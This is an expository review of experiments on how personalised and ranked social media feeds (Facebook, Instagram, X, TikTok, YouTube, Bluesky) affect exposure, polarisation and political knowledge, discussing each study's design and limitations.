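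In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to switch personalisation off for four weeks. Afterwards they used the app less than the control group and said they worked or studied more efficiently. Neither their cognitive ability nor the polarisation of their opinions changed. Four weeks may be too short to change opinions formed over years, and much of what people watch on a short-video app has nothing to do with politics.

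*For you vs. for everyone* followed 88 TikTok users for a week on their usual feed and then a week on a less personalised one. In the second week they opened the app less often, spent less time on it and enjoyed it less, but felt more in control of their use. Everyone used the feeds in that order, so a busier second week or the daily questionnaires could explain some of the change. A larger trial avoids this problem by keeping a control group on the normal feed. *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2025 conference talk, described it as still under way, with 700 users and political polarisation among its outcomes.

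The loss of enjoyment matters for the law as well as for the companies. If an unprofiled feed is dull, few people will keep using it, and those who do may differ from everyone else. A trial that pays people to switch to such a feed shows how it affects typical users, but not how many would choose it.

### From podcasts and shopping to knowledge

The effect on concentration is likely to carry over to knowledge, because it depends on how lists work, not on what they contain. A news site that shows everyone the same ten articles will concentrate reading on those ten, just as a shop does with products. Whether this concentration is good or bad depends on the subject. Ten customers lose nothing by buying ten different teapots, but if ten voters read about ten different things and only one learns about the budget, they lose some of the common ground that Sunstein thought democracy needs. However,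 a common selection would leave out an article about a rare disease that only a few people need.

Clicks and sales are a better test of a teapot than of an article, because a customer soon finds out if a teapot drips and can return it. A reader may never discover that an article was wrong, or that a better one was further down the list. If she doesn't, an algorithm that learns from her clicks gets no signal of the mistake.

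A narrower range doesn't necessarily mean that people know less, either. Suppose Ruth would ignore a list of popular podcasts, but a personal list leads her to a history series. All her listening falls into one category, so her entropy is 0, but she has learned some history she would otherwise have missed. Spotify's trial brought in many such new listeners, but it didn't test what anyone had learned.

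The search experiments came closer to measuring beliefs, since they asked people what they thought of the candidates before and after reading. But everyone in a group saw the same ranking, so these experiments can't show whether a personal ranking would have changed people's opinions more. The German trial did personalise the news, although every reader still saw the editor's three top stories first.

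## Experiments that switch off or alter a social media feed

The trials at Spotify and Alibaba compared a personalised selection with one shared by large groups of people. Trials on social media feeds rarely do this. Most replace the ranked feed with a chronological one, which still differs from person to person. Others keep the ranked feed and change some of its content.

Two people can see fewer of the same posts in a chronological feed than in a ranked one. Suppose Ruth and Omar each follow 100 accounts, ten of which are the same, and every account posts once a day. In chronological order, ten of their 100 daily posts are the same. A ranked feed of the same length might give half its places to accounts they don't follow, and 20 of those posts might be popular ones that both of them see. If five posts from the accounts they both follow also remain, they have 25 posts in common. These trials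 can show what happens when a platform stops using predictions to choose people's posts, but not how giving everyone the same feed would have affected them.

### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

During the American election campaign of 2020, academics and researchers at Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) published the results as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over the text, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The same summary lists how the content of people's feeds changed:

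| Content | Average share of the feed | Change with a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% |
| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil, Instagram | 1.6% | no decrease |

These are relative changes, so untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6 to about 4.4 per cent of a Facebook feed. Compared with a chronological feed, Facebook's ranking tilted the feed towards rude posts and away from politics and unreliable sources. That is a common tilt, though more mixed than critics of engagement ranking usually describe.

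Facebook's ranking in late 2020 doesn't seem to have surrounded people with their own side's politics any more than their choice of friends and pages already did. The chronological feed did contain more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But Messing, the former Facebook researcher, pointed out in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the ranked feed contained more from both opponents and like-minded sources. When he looked only at political content, the ranked feed had less from like-minded sources than the chronological one.

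The chronological feed had no significant effect on people's opinions on issues, their hostility towards the other party or their political knowledge, but it did reduce the time they spent on the platforms. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time on the platforms each day than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more.

Dean Eckles, who worked at Facebook until 2017, wrote down his predictions before he saw the results. In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (2023), he reported that he had expected the chronological feed to cut time spent on Facebook by 8 per cent, but the actual drop was 21 per cent. He suggested a feedback loop in which people who log in less also post less, so they get fewer likes and comments and have less reason to log in.

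He had expected tiny effects on attitudes, of 0.02 standard deviations or smaller. But the standard errors in the survey results were at least 0.01, so the researchers could only detect effects of about 0.02 or more. Their results rule out large changes over three months, but not small ones that might build up over years.

The main analysis gives some participants more weight than others so that the sample resembles American users in general, which makes the estimates less precise. Eckles also noted that without this weighting, the chronological feed reduced news knowledge by 0.035 standard deviations, an effect that does not appear in the headline results. A drop of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. People may have learned less because they used Facebook less, not because of the order of the posts.

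### The emergency changes of November 2020

Meta changed its ordinary ranking during the trial. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company introduced 63 "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The participants who kept the ranked feed were the comparison group, so the feed used for comparison changed partway through. Guess and colleagues had not reported the changes.

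Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Meta's data to measure how often Facebook users viewed news from more than a thousand outlets. From election day until early March 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 per cent lower than before. They concluded that the emergency measures might explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

Untrustworthy sources made up 2.6 per cent of the ranked feed and 4.4 per cent of the chronological one, so the ranked figure was 41 per cent lower. If the measures cut the ranked figure by 24 per cent, it would have been about 3.4 per cent without them, or about 22 per cent below the chronological figure. This rough estimate probably overcorrects, because the measures could have affected only a little over half of the trial. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. On the other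 hand, false claims may have surged after the election and hidden part of the measures' effect.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This partly answers the objection, because it allows for Facebook's ranking changing over time, but a reader would still assume that the ranking had stayed the same during the three-month trial.

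The objection means that the trial tested an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking. This mainly affects the findings on what people saw, and the objection doesn't show that the chronological feed changed anyone's attitudes. Meta seems to have changed the reliability of news in millions of personal feeds within weeks through central decisions, which some employees said it later reversed for the sake of growth. The company still influenced what its users had in common after their feeds became personal.

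### Turning X's algorithm on as well as off

Facebook's trial could only test what happens when people lose a ranked feed they are used to. In 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could test switching in both directions. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement, and asked which feed they already used. They then paid each person to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September.

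Of the 4,965 people who finished the experiment, 76 per cent had started on X's default ranked feed and 24 per cent on the chronological one. About half of each group had to switch. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between those who had to switch and those who stayed on their old feed. An asterisk marks differences that were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
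|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6* |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9* |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0* |
| Did not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8* |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2* |

For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the investigations unacceptable, against 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the ranking on made people's answers 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't change in either direction.

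If switching the ranking off reversed the effect of switching it on, the index should have fallen by about 0.12. The estimate was instead a rise of 0.02. Three times as many people took part in this comparison as in the one that switched the ranking on, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the difference.

The researchers also used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. These categories overlap:

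| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent for Democrats, and from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent for Republicans and independents. A filter bubble would have shown Democrats fewer conservative posts, but both groups' feeds tilted in the same direction. Morosini and colleagues found a similar tilt when they sent AI agents to X a year later. However, the ranking raised posts from political activists on a user's own side more strongly than posts from activists on the other side, for both camps, so on this measure it also narrowed what people saw.

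The largest change in the table is the drop in posts from news outlets, which made up more than a quarter of the chronological feed and about a ninth of the ranked one. The share fell by more than half for both liberal and conservative outlets. For a reader who wants to know what happened that day, this drop may matter more than seeing one or two more conservative posts.

Feeds tilted the same way for both camps, but the change in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly moved. Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample is too small for firm comparisons between parties. People who already sympathise with a message may plausibly be easier to persuade, however, and if so, the same tilt could push two camps further apart.

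The trial can't show that personal data caused any of this, because switching feeds also changed which accounts and kinds of post people saw and how long they spent on X. If X had shown everybody the same list, with more posts from conservative activists and less news, opinions might have shifted just as much.

### The accounts that people keep

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the ranking on and switching it off to the accounts people follow while it is on. Suppose Omar follows 20 accounts, none of them run by activists. The ranked feed shows him activists' posts, and over seven weeks he follows five of those activists. Switching the ranking off then removes posts from accounts he doesn't follow, but if the 25 accounts he now follows post equally often, a fifth of his chronological feed still comes from activists.

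The researchers collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative accounts, particularly conservative activists, than people who stayed on the chronological feed. They didn't follow more liberal accounts or news outlets. Those who switched the ranking off kept much the same mix of accounts as before.

The researchers then worked out what people's chronological feeds would contain after the trial. For those who had switched to the ranked feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60 per cent. The margin of error is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, but the result suggests that a period of personal ranking can change the feed that people later choose for themselves. Omar chose all 25 accounts, but he found five of them because X showed them to him, so self-selected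 and pre-selected personalisation are hard to separate.

Earlier recommendations might also explain why a chronological feed did not change Facebook users' attitudes. These users had spent years with a ranked feed, and the chronological feed still showed them friends, pages and groups that Facebook may have recommended. The lasting effect of recommendations would also limit the benefit of laws that entitle people to a feed without profiling, because users who opt out still follow the same accounts.

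However, no participant in the trial had the ranking switched on and then off again, so the explanation combines results from people who were new to the ranked feed with results from people who were used to it. Opinions can also last without help from a feed. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare such trials to taking the language app Duolingo away from long-time users for a week. The users would still speak the language, but this wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. If opinions last in the same way, clearing Omar's list of accounts wouldn't change his mind either.

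Only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, and they may also have been different from the rest because they had deliberately turned down X's default. They were somewhat older and more educated, and more of them used X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics and got similar results, but they couldn't rule out differences they hadn't measured, such as a stronger wish for control. Someone who has avoided the ranked feed for years might react to it more strongly than a typical user would.

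The results also come from one platform in one summer, less than a year after Elon Musk bought it. About 85 per cent of participants reported mostly or always keeping to the assigned feed. A ranking that promoted both sides equally might leave average views unchanged, or might move each side in its own direction.

### Fewer posts from one's own side

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues tested the narrowing claim more directly in *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), also part of the collaboration with Meta. The median Facebook user got 50.4 per cent of their content from politically like-minded sources and 14.7 per cent from sources on the other side, with the rest from sources in between. For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers cut the like-minded share of participants' feeds by about a third but left the feeds ranked, as Guess explained in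 the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

Making people's feeds less one-sided had no measurable effect on their hostility towards the other party, how extreme their views were, their opinions of the candidates or their belief in false claims. If a one-sided feed were keeping people's opinions extreme from week to week, this change should have moderated them at least slightly.

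However, the label "like-minded" applies to sources, not individual posts. A cousin who votes the same way as Ruth is a like-minded source even when he posts holiday photographs. Only a small part of what people saw concerned politics, so much of what the researchers removed was unlikely to influence anyone's politics. People had also been forming their opinions for years, so the difficulty with the Duolingo example applies here too.

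In another of these trials, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 per cent. People's political attitudes didn't change significantly, but they knew less about the news. Guess explained in the Center for Social Media and Politics summary that removing reshares also removes content from trustworthy sources, which is more common among reshares than content from untrustworthy ones. A change that seems to improve a feed's quality can therefore leave people less informed.

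A fourth trial, reported in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), reduced content from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation by about 70 per cent. This had no measurable effects on a long list of outcomes. Average users had seen little of this content to begin with, and most of it went to a small number of people, so an average across all participants can hide a change among those few.

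The four trials that found no effect on attitudes aren't fully independent, so together they are weaker evidence than they may seem. All of them tested the same company's platforms during the same election, when many Americans were hearing about politics from many sources and had already made up their minds.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Outsiders can't change YouTube's recommendations, so for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked and worked like YouTube. They recruited 8,883 Americans across four experiments. In three of these, each participant first watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations, watching up to five in all. The videos and the links between them came from YouTube.

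The researchers varied the mix of recommendations. In the balanced version, two of the four recommended videos agreed with the video the person had just watched and two opposed it. In the slanted version, three agreed and one opposed. People with liberal or conservative views on the subject started with a video from their own side. Moderates started with a video from a randomly chosen side.

The slanted version affects viewing less than it might seem to, because its recommendations follow the side of the latest video rather than the first. If viewers pick at random, the chance of a video on the same side as the starting one is 75 per cent at the first choice, 62.5 at the second, 56 at the third and 53 at the fourth. It falls because some viewers choose a video from the other side and then get recommendations slanted that way. The average is about 62 per cent, 12 points more than in the balanced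 version.

In the experiments, the slanted version raised the share of own-side videos by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. People in every group also chose their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have by clicking at random. Both the recommendations and the viewers' tastes therefore influenced what people watched.

Opinions hardly changed. Liu and colleagues measured them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, but most of the differences between the two versions were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions came from one of the two minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five moving one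 step on every five-point question.

The starting video had a clearer effect. Moderates who began with a conservative video ended up more conservative than those who began with a liberal one, by two or three times the smallest shift that the experiments could reliably detect. A single session on the site could therefore change opinions, which makes the finding that recommendations had a weak effect more convincing. The extra slant in the recommendations changed too little of what people watched, or changed it too late in the session, to shift their opinions much.

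In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave people no choice of videos and showed some of them a series that became steadily more extreme, as in the "rabbit hole" story. This had no substantial effect on attitudes either. Recommendations the researchers collected from YouTube itself did not become more extreme from one video to the next, and extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

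Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, so the experiments can't show what months of viewing would do. Both subjects were also familiar, and many people already had opinions on them. The site kept no long-term profile, so two people who had just watched the same video got recommendations with the same slant, however different their histories were. The experiments therefore test whether a narrow selection of videos changes people's opinions, which matters for the filter bubble theory even though the narrowness didn't come from personal data.

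### Posts that set people against each other

Some researchers have changed the tone of people's feeds instead of the mix of sources. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or support for undemocratic measures. For about ten days, the extension moved these posts down for some people and up for others.

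People who saw fewer such posts became about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became about two points colder. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. The people who saw fewer such posts also spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, so a company that ranks by engagement has some reason not to make this change itself.

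Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts make people more hostile, and that reordering a feed can change how many hostile posts people see. They didn't compare X's ranking with an unranked feed, so Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* overstates the conclusion in its title. Gauthier and colleagues did make that comparison, and found no effect on hostility between the parties. Both results can be correct if X's ranked and unranked feeds differed less in how many hostile posts they showed than the feeds that the extension produced. Everyone in Piccardi's trial also kept a personal feed, so the effect came from the kind of post, not from whether the selection was personal.

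In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues compared people's immediate reactions to individual posts from Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds. After each post, they asked people how it made them feel about their own political side and the other. Posts from the ranked feed left people feeling better about their own side and worse about the other. These reactions might fade before a survey several weeks later, which would explain why the Facebook researchers found no change.

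*Value misalignment of X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, published in PNAS in August 2026, suggests how a ranking might come to select posts that people dislike. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that X showed more "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger, to people who called themselves Democrats. According to The A.V. Club's *X's algorithm effectively ragebaits Democrats*, the researchers asked volunteers about their values and then monitored which posts they engaged with. Replies had an especially strong effect on what X showed them next.

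Suppose Ruth writes angry replies to posts she hates, while Omar scrolls past the ones he hates. A system that treats every reply as a sign of interest will send Ruth more of those posts and leave Omar's feed unchanged. The same rule therefore gives them different feeds. Ruth's would contain plenty of opposing views and would hardly be a filter bubble, but few people would call it a good way to learn what the other side thinks. The researchers observed people's behaviour rather than assigning them to different feeds, so the results can't show how much of the gap between Democrats and others comes from replies. 404 Media notes that the exact reason is unclear.

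Researchers need control over the ranking to separate the effects of a user's profile from those of the ranking's objective. The social network Bluesky allows this because anyone can build a feed for it. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), researchers assigned feeds to about 2,000 Bluesky users for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Their system estimated which posts each person was most likely to engage with, then ordered posts by a rule that depended on the person's group. Broadly, this design keeps the personal prediction and varies what the ranking rewards.

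Besides asking about party loyalty, the Bluesky researchers had participants estimate each week what percentage of posts on the platform were toxic political content, and how acceptable other users found such posts. Unlike a party preference, an estimate of how common toxic posts are can be wrong, and the researchers could check it against the roughly 20 million posts they collected during the trial.

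### When everyone else keeps the old feed

All these trials changed the feeds of a small number of people and left the rest of the platform unchanged. On a social network, one participant's treatment often affects another's outcome, although statisticians normally assume it doesn't. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends discovered through their ranked feeds and passed on. The ranking therefore still influences that person's feed, which shrinks the difference between the trial's two groups.

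The main illustration is an electricity grid. Suppose researchers want to know whether surges in demand cause blackouts, so they create surges at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates, and there is no blackout. If they create surges at many substations, the whole grid fails, including the parts they left alone. In both cases, the substations with surges fare the same as those without, and a careless observer would conclude that surges are harmless.

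Small trials also miss changes in what people write. Suppose the newspaper that rewrote its headlines to win reshares has 100,000 readers on a platform. A calm headline reaches 20 per cent of those with a ranked feed and an angry one reaches 40 per cent, while either reaches 25 per cent of those with a chronological feed. If a trial moves 1 per cent of readers to the chronological feed, the calm headline reaches 20,050 people and the angry one 39,850. The angry headline still reaches nearly twice as many people, so the newspaper has no reason to change. If the platform moved all 100,000 readers, either headline would reach 25,000 people, and the newspaper would no longer gain readers by choosing the angry one.

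The researchers who worked with Meta acknowledged this. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, quotes their statement that "our design cannot speak to 'general equilibrium' effects", meaning the effects of a change that applies to everyone. He complains that such caveats leave it unclear what we can learn from the trials. At least for the chronological feed, a reasonable answer is that the trial estimates what happens to one person who switches when nobody else does, which is the position of a user who takes up the option EU law gives her. The estimate is a poor guide to the effects of a law that would change everyone's feed.

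Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose assigning whole groups of connected people to the same kind of feed. If a trial includes 1 per cent of users at random, someone with 100 friends will have about one friend in it. If the researchers assign her and all her friends together, most of what they pass on to one another will come from the same kind of feed. As of 2025, they knew of no social media trial that had done this fully. Such a trial still would not measure how a newspaper responds to the change in feeds, because a newspaper writes for far more people than one group of friends.

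They also recommend combining trials with models and with records of whole platforms, and give an example in which this made an effect look smaller. On X, users can attach "community notes" to misleading posts. These are short corrections that other users have rated as helpful. The notes seemed to have a large effect on the posts that carried them. But when researchers put that effect into a model of how posts spread, fitted to data from the 2020 election, it predicted that people's overall exposure to misinformation would hardly change, because influential accounts spread many false posts before a note appears and most posts never get one. Later platform records confirmed that the notes came too late to reduce engagement with misinformation by much.

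## Studies of what people know and whether they know the same things

Most trials of feeds measured which posts people saw, how long they stayed on the platform and what they thought of the other political party. Few tested what people had learned. Such a test also has to distinguish how much each person knows from how much people know in common.

Suppose ten important events happen in a week. If Ruth and Omar read the same front page, they might both learn about the same five. If each read a personalised selection instead, Ruth might learn about the first six and Omar about the last six. Each would know about more events, but they would have only two in common instead of five. A test that reported average scores would show an improvement.

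### Learning about politics on social media

Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner pooled 76 studies, with more than 440,000 participants, in *Do people learn about politics on social media?* They found "no observable political knowledge gains" from using Facebook, Twitter or social networks in general, according to Reason's *Social Media Interaction Does Not Improve Political Knowledge*. This held for general knowledge and for knowledge of particular policies and campaigns, during elections and between them, even when people used social media specifically for news.

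Comparing heavy users with light users can mislead in either direction. People who care about politics may look for it on social media, which would make the platforms seem more educational than they are. Others may rely on a feed because newspapers bore them, which would make the platforms seem less so. Yang and González-Bailón (2025) note in *More platforms, less attention to news?* that people are also unreliable when they report how much news they consume. Random errors in those reports tend to hide any real link with knowledge. Trials that randomly assign people to leave a platform largely avoid these problems.

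### Paying people to leave Facebook

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) was part of the same collaboration with Meta that tested chronological feeds. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid about a quarter of the participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to deactivate theirs for only the first of those weeks.

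Afterwards, everyone took a three-part quiz on the candidates' policies, which of several plausible news events had really happened, and which of several widely shared claims were true. The table gives the effect of leaving Facebook in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Part of the quiz | Effect of leaving Facebook |
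|---|---|
| Recent news events | −0.098 |
| Telling true claims from false ones | +0.042* |
| All three parts together | −0.033* |

A drop of 0.098 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. That is a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. People who left were less likely to know, for example, that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court, or that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap Michigan's governor.

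They were also less likely to believe three false claims, including one that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. Their belief in the true claims did not change. The evidence for the drop in false beliefs is weaker, because a difference this large would appear by chance about once in 80 tests and the researchers ran many tests. If both effects are real, people were picking up both real news and false claims from Facebook, and most of this does not show in the overall score.

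People who left Facebook did little to replace the news they lost. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, the comparison group spent about 43 minutes a day on Facebook. Those who left spent about ten more minutes a day on other social apps, including Instagram, but only one more minute on news apps. Leaving Instagram had almost no effect on the overall score.

Some of the same economists had earlier paid people to leave Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections (Allcott and colleagues, 2020). They randomly assigned 2,897 people and found a loss of news knowledge of similar size, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual election.

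These losses are compatible with Amsalem and Zoizner's finding. The trial's news questions covered events from the previous few weeks, and people can miss a month of news and still know how Congress works. The participants were also unusual, since only about one in 530 of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited ended up in the main sample. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook users in general, but people who will give up Facebook for $150 may depend on it less than others.

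The trial can't show what personalisation contributed, because leaving Facebook removes friends, groups, advertisements and ranking all at once. In two narrower trials from the same election, giving people a chronological feed had no significant effect on their political knowledge, while removing reshared posts reduced their knowledge of the news. The amount of news in a feed may therefore matter more for what people know than whether the platform orders the feed by predicted engagement.

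### Whether audiences still share their news sources

Sunstein feared that citizens would lose the common experience that newspapers and broadcasters had given them. If that were happening, online news outlets should share less of their audience with one another than print and broadcast outlets do. Fletcher and Nielsen (2017) tested this in *Are News Audiences Increasingly Fragmented?*, using a 2016 survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries.

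Some overlap between audiences arises by chance. If one outlet reaches 40 per cent of people and another reaches 30 per cent, 12 per cent would be expected to use both by chance. Fletcher and Nielsen counted two outlets as linked only if significantly more people used both in a week than expected by chance. They compared the 14 most popular outlets in each country, which make 91 possible pairs. The table shows the share of those pairs that were linked.

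| Country | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 64% |
| Denmark | 53% | 69% |
| Germany | 70% | 90% |
| France | 70% | 80% |
| Spain | 80% | 88% |
| United States | 82% | 91% |

Online audiences overlapped more than offline audiences in every country surveyed, though the difference was statistically significant only in Germany. This is reasonable evidence that online audiences were no more fragmented, at least among popular outlets. The survey couldn't cover small sites, where people with unusual interests might be reading very different things.

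Overlap between outlets is an imperfect measure of common ground, because widespread use of a single source can make a country seem fragmented. Britain has the fewest links, yet 78 per cent of its respondents had used the BBC that week, and many of them had used nothing else. If everyone in Britain used the BBC, its overlap with any newspaper would be exactly what we would expect by chance, so the method would find no link.

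Yang, Majó-Vázquez and colleagues (2020) used browsing records instead of people's memories. *Exposure to news grows less fragmented with an increase in mobile access* covers visits to 424 news outlets by a large American panel from October 2014 to December 2018. In data from desktop computers alone, the overlap between outlets' audiences seemed to be shrinking. When the researchers added data from phones and tablets, they found that it was growing. Differences in the audiences' politics explained at most 16 per cent of the variation in overlap between outlets.

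Both studies could miss the effects of personalisation because they count outlets rather than articles. Fletcher and Nielsen acknowledge that a shared agenda depends on content. Yang and colleagues recorded visits to news sites but not the headlines people read in a feed without clicking, and a profile has the most influence in a feed.

People who read the same article may learn different things from it. Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues (2026) argue in *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in 18 Countries* that greater media choice has cast doubt on the established idea that people learn about politics from the news.

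The largest gap may be between people who follow the news and people who don't. Yang and colleagues found that more than half of American internet users read no online news. Yang and González-Bailón then tracked about 55,000 Americans across television, the web and YouTube between 2016 and 2019. People who got news on several platforms spent more time on news overall, which widened the gap between them and people who avoided it. But the web data came only from desktop computers, and leaving out phones had changed the conclusion of the 2020 study.

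A feed that uses a profile could widen that gap further by showing less politics to people who scroll past it. A feed could also narrow it by showing them an occasional headline they would never have looked for. Records of total news use can't separate these effects.

### Whether people name the same issues

People can also share an agenda, meaning a sense of which issues matter most. Pollsters often ask for the most important issue facing the country, and the answers give a simple measure of agreement: the chance that two randomly chosen people name the same issue. If 40 per cent say the economy, 30 per cent health and 30 per cent immigration, that chance is

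0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34

If the share of people naming the economy rises to 60 per cent and the shares naming the other two issues fall to 20 per cent each, the chance that two people picked at random name the same issue is 0.44. People now agree more, but this may be because something pushed them all towards the same issue. Feeds that all favour one issue could therefore make people's agendas more alike.

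In the trial on X, switching on the ranking moved people's priorities towards issues that Republicans stress, which is experimental evidence that a feed can change what people consider important. But this result is an average across participants, and doesn't show whether their priorities became more or less alike.

Recent claims about the loss of a shared agenda often go further than their evidence. IPPR's *Revealed*, a 2026 press release from a British think tank, argues that personalised feeds are fragmenting society by making people less likely to see what others see. In the research behind it, 1,000 people were asked to sort the top four posts in their feeds by type. Their answers can show how many posts come from strangers, but not whether two people saw the same post.

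### What people want from their feeds

Surveys are the right tool for finding out what people want. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 per cent of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26 per cent algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 38 per cent prefer chronological feeds and 44 per cent algorithmic ones.

Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which discussed YouGov's data in late August, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. Alternatively, people who already like ranked feeds may use social media more. Age may also be part of the explanation, since Sky TG24 reports a strong link between age and the preference for chronological order.

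The wording of the question also matters. In an older survey, YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, respondents rated each kind of feed separately, and 41 per cent rated chronological order very good and another 35 per cent somewhat good. Respondents could approve of both kinds, so these figures show that people find chronological order acceptable, not that they would choose it.

Most participants in the trial on X had been using the default ranked feed even though a chronological one was available. Some may have preferred it, and others may never have thought about the setting. The TikTok users who tried a less personalised feed enjoyed the app less but felt more in control, so a person can have good reasons for wanting either kind of feed.

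It is harder to establish whether people know that a system is personalising what they see. Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* reports that 94 per cent of regular social media users have acted to manage what their feeds show them. This suggests that most of them realise that feeds respond to their behaviour, though the figure comes from a marketing consultancy. The figure does not cover web search. The audits found little personalisation there, so people may be more likely to overestimate it than to underestimate it.

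### Why people can't report their own filter bubble

Surveys are much less useful for finding out whether someone is in a filter bubble. Respondents can describe the posts they saw but not the ones the platform left out, and they rarely see anyone else's feed for comparison. They also remember some posts better than others. If a tenth of someone's feed comes from political opponents and makes them furious, they may recall it as half.

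Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026) tried to measure filter bubbles with a questionnaire in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*. In the spring of 2025, before an election, 451 Romanian Facebook users rated statements such as "I feel that opinions in the feed reinforce my existing beliefs". The largest group of respondents was younger people who knew a lot about algorithms but reported strong confirmation bias. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues concluded that awareness alone doesn't protect people.

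The researchers tested whether respondents answered related statements consistently. Respondents did so on the final scales, but their answers on a fifth scale, about echo chambers, were so inconsistent that the researchers dropped it. Even consistent answers can all be wrong. Someone who has read about filter bubbles and believes he is in one will tend to agree with every statement about them, whatever his feed contains.

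The sample is also a problem, because the researchers recruited people through social media and personal contacts, and only 6.8 per cent of those who opened the survey finished it. The researchers can describe how these respondents think about their feeds, but they would have needed records of the feeds to find out whether algorithms were narrowing what respondents saw.

### Testing personalisation and knowledge together

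To isolate the effect of personalisation on knowledge, a trial has to change only whether the selection is personal and then test what people have learned. Few trials come close:

| Trial | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | access to the whole platform | knowledge, opinions and political activity |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | ranked or chronological feed | knowledge, opinions and use |
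| Holtz and colleagues, Spotify | popular or personal podcasts | listening |
| Claussen and colleagues, German news site | editor's or personal choice of one article | clicks |
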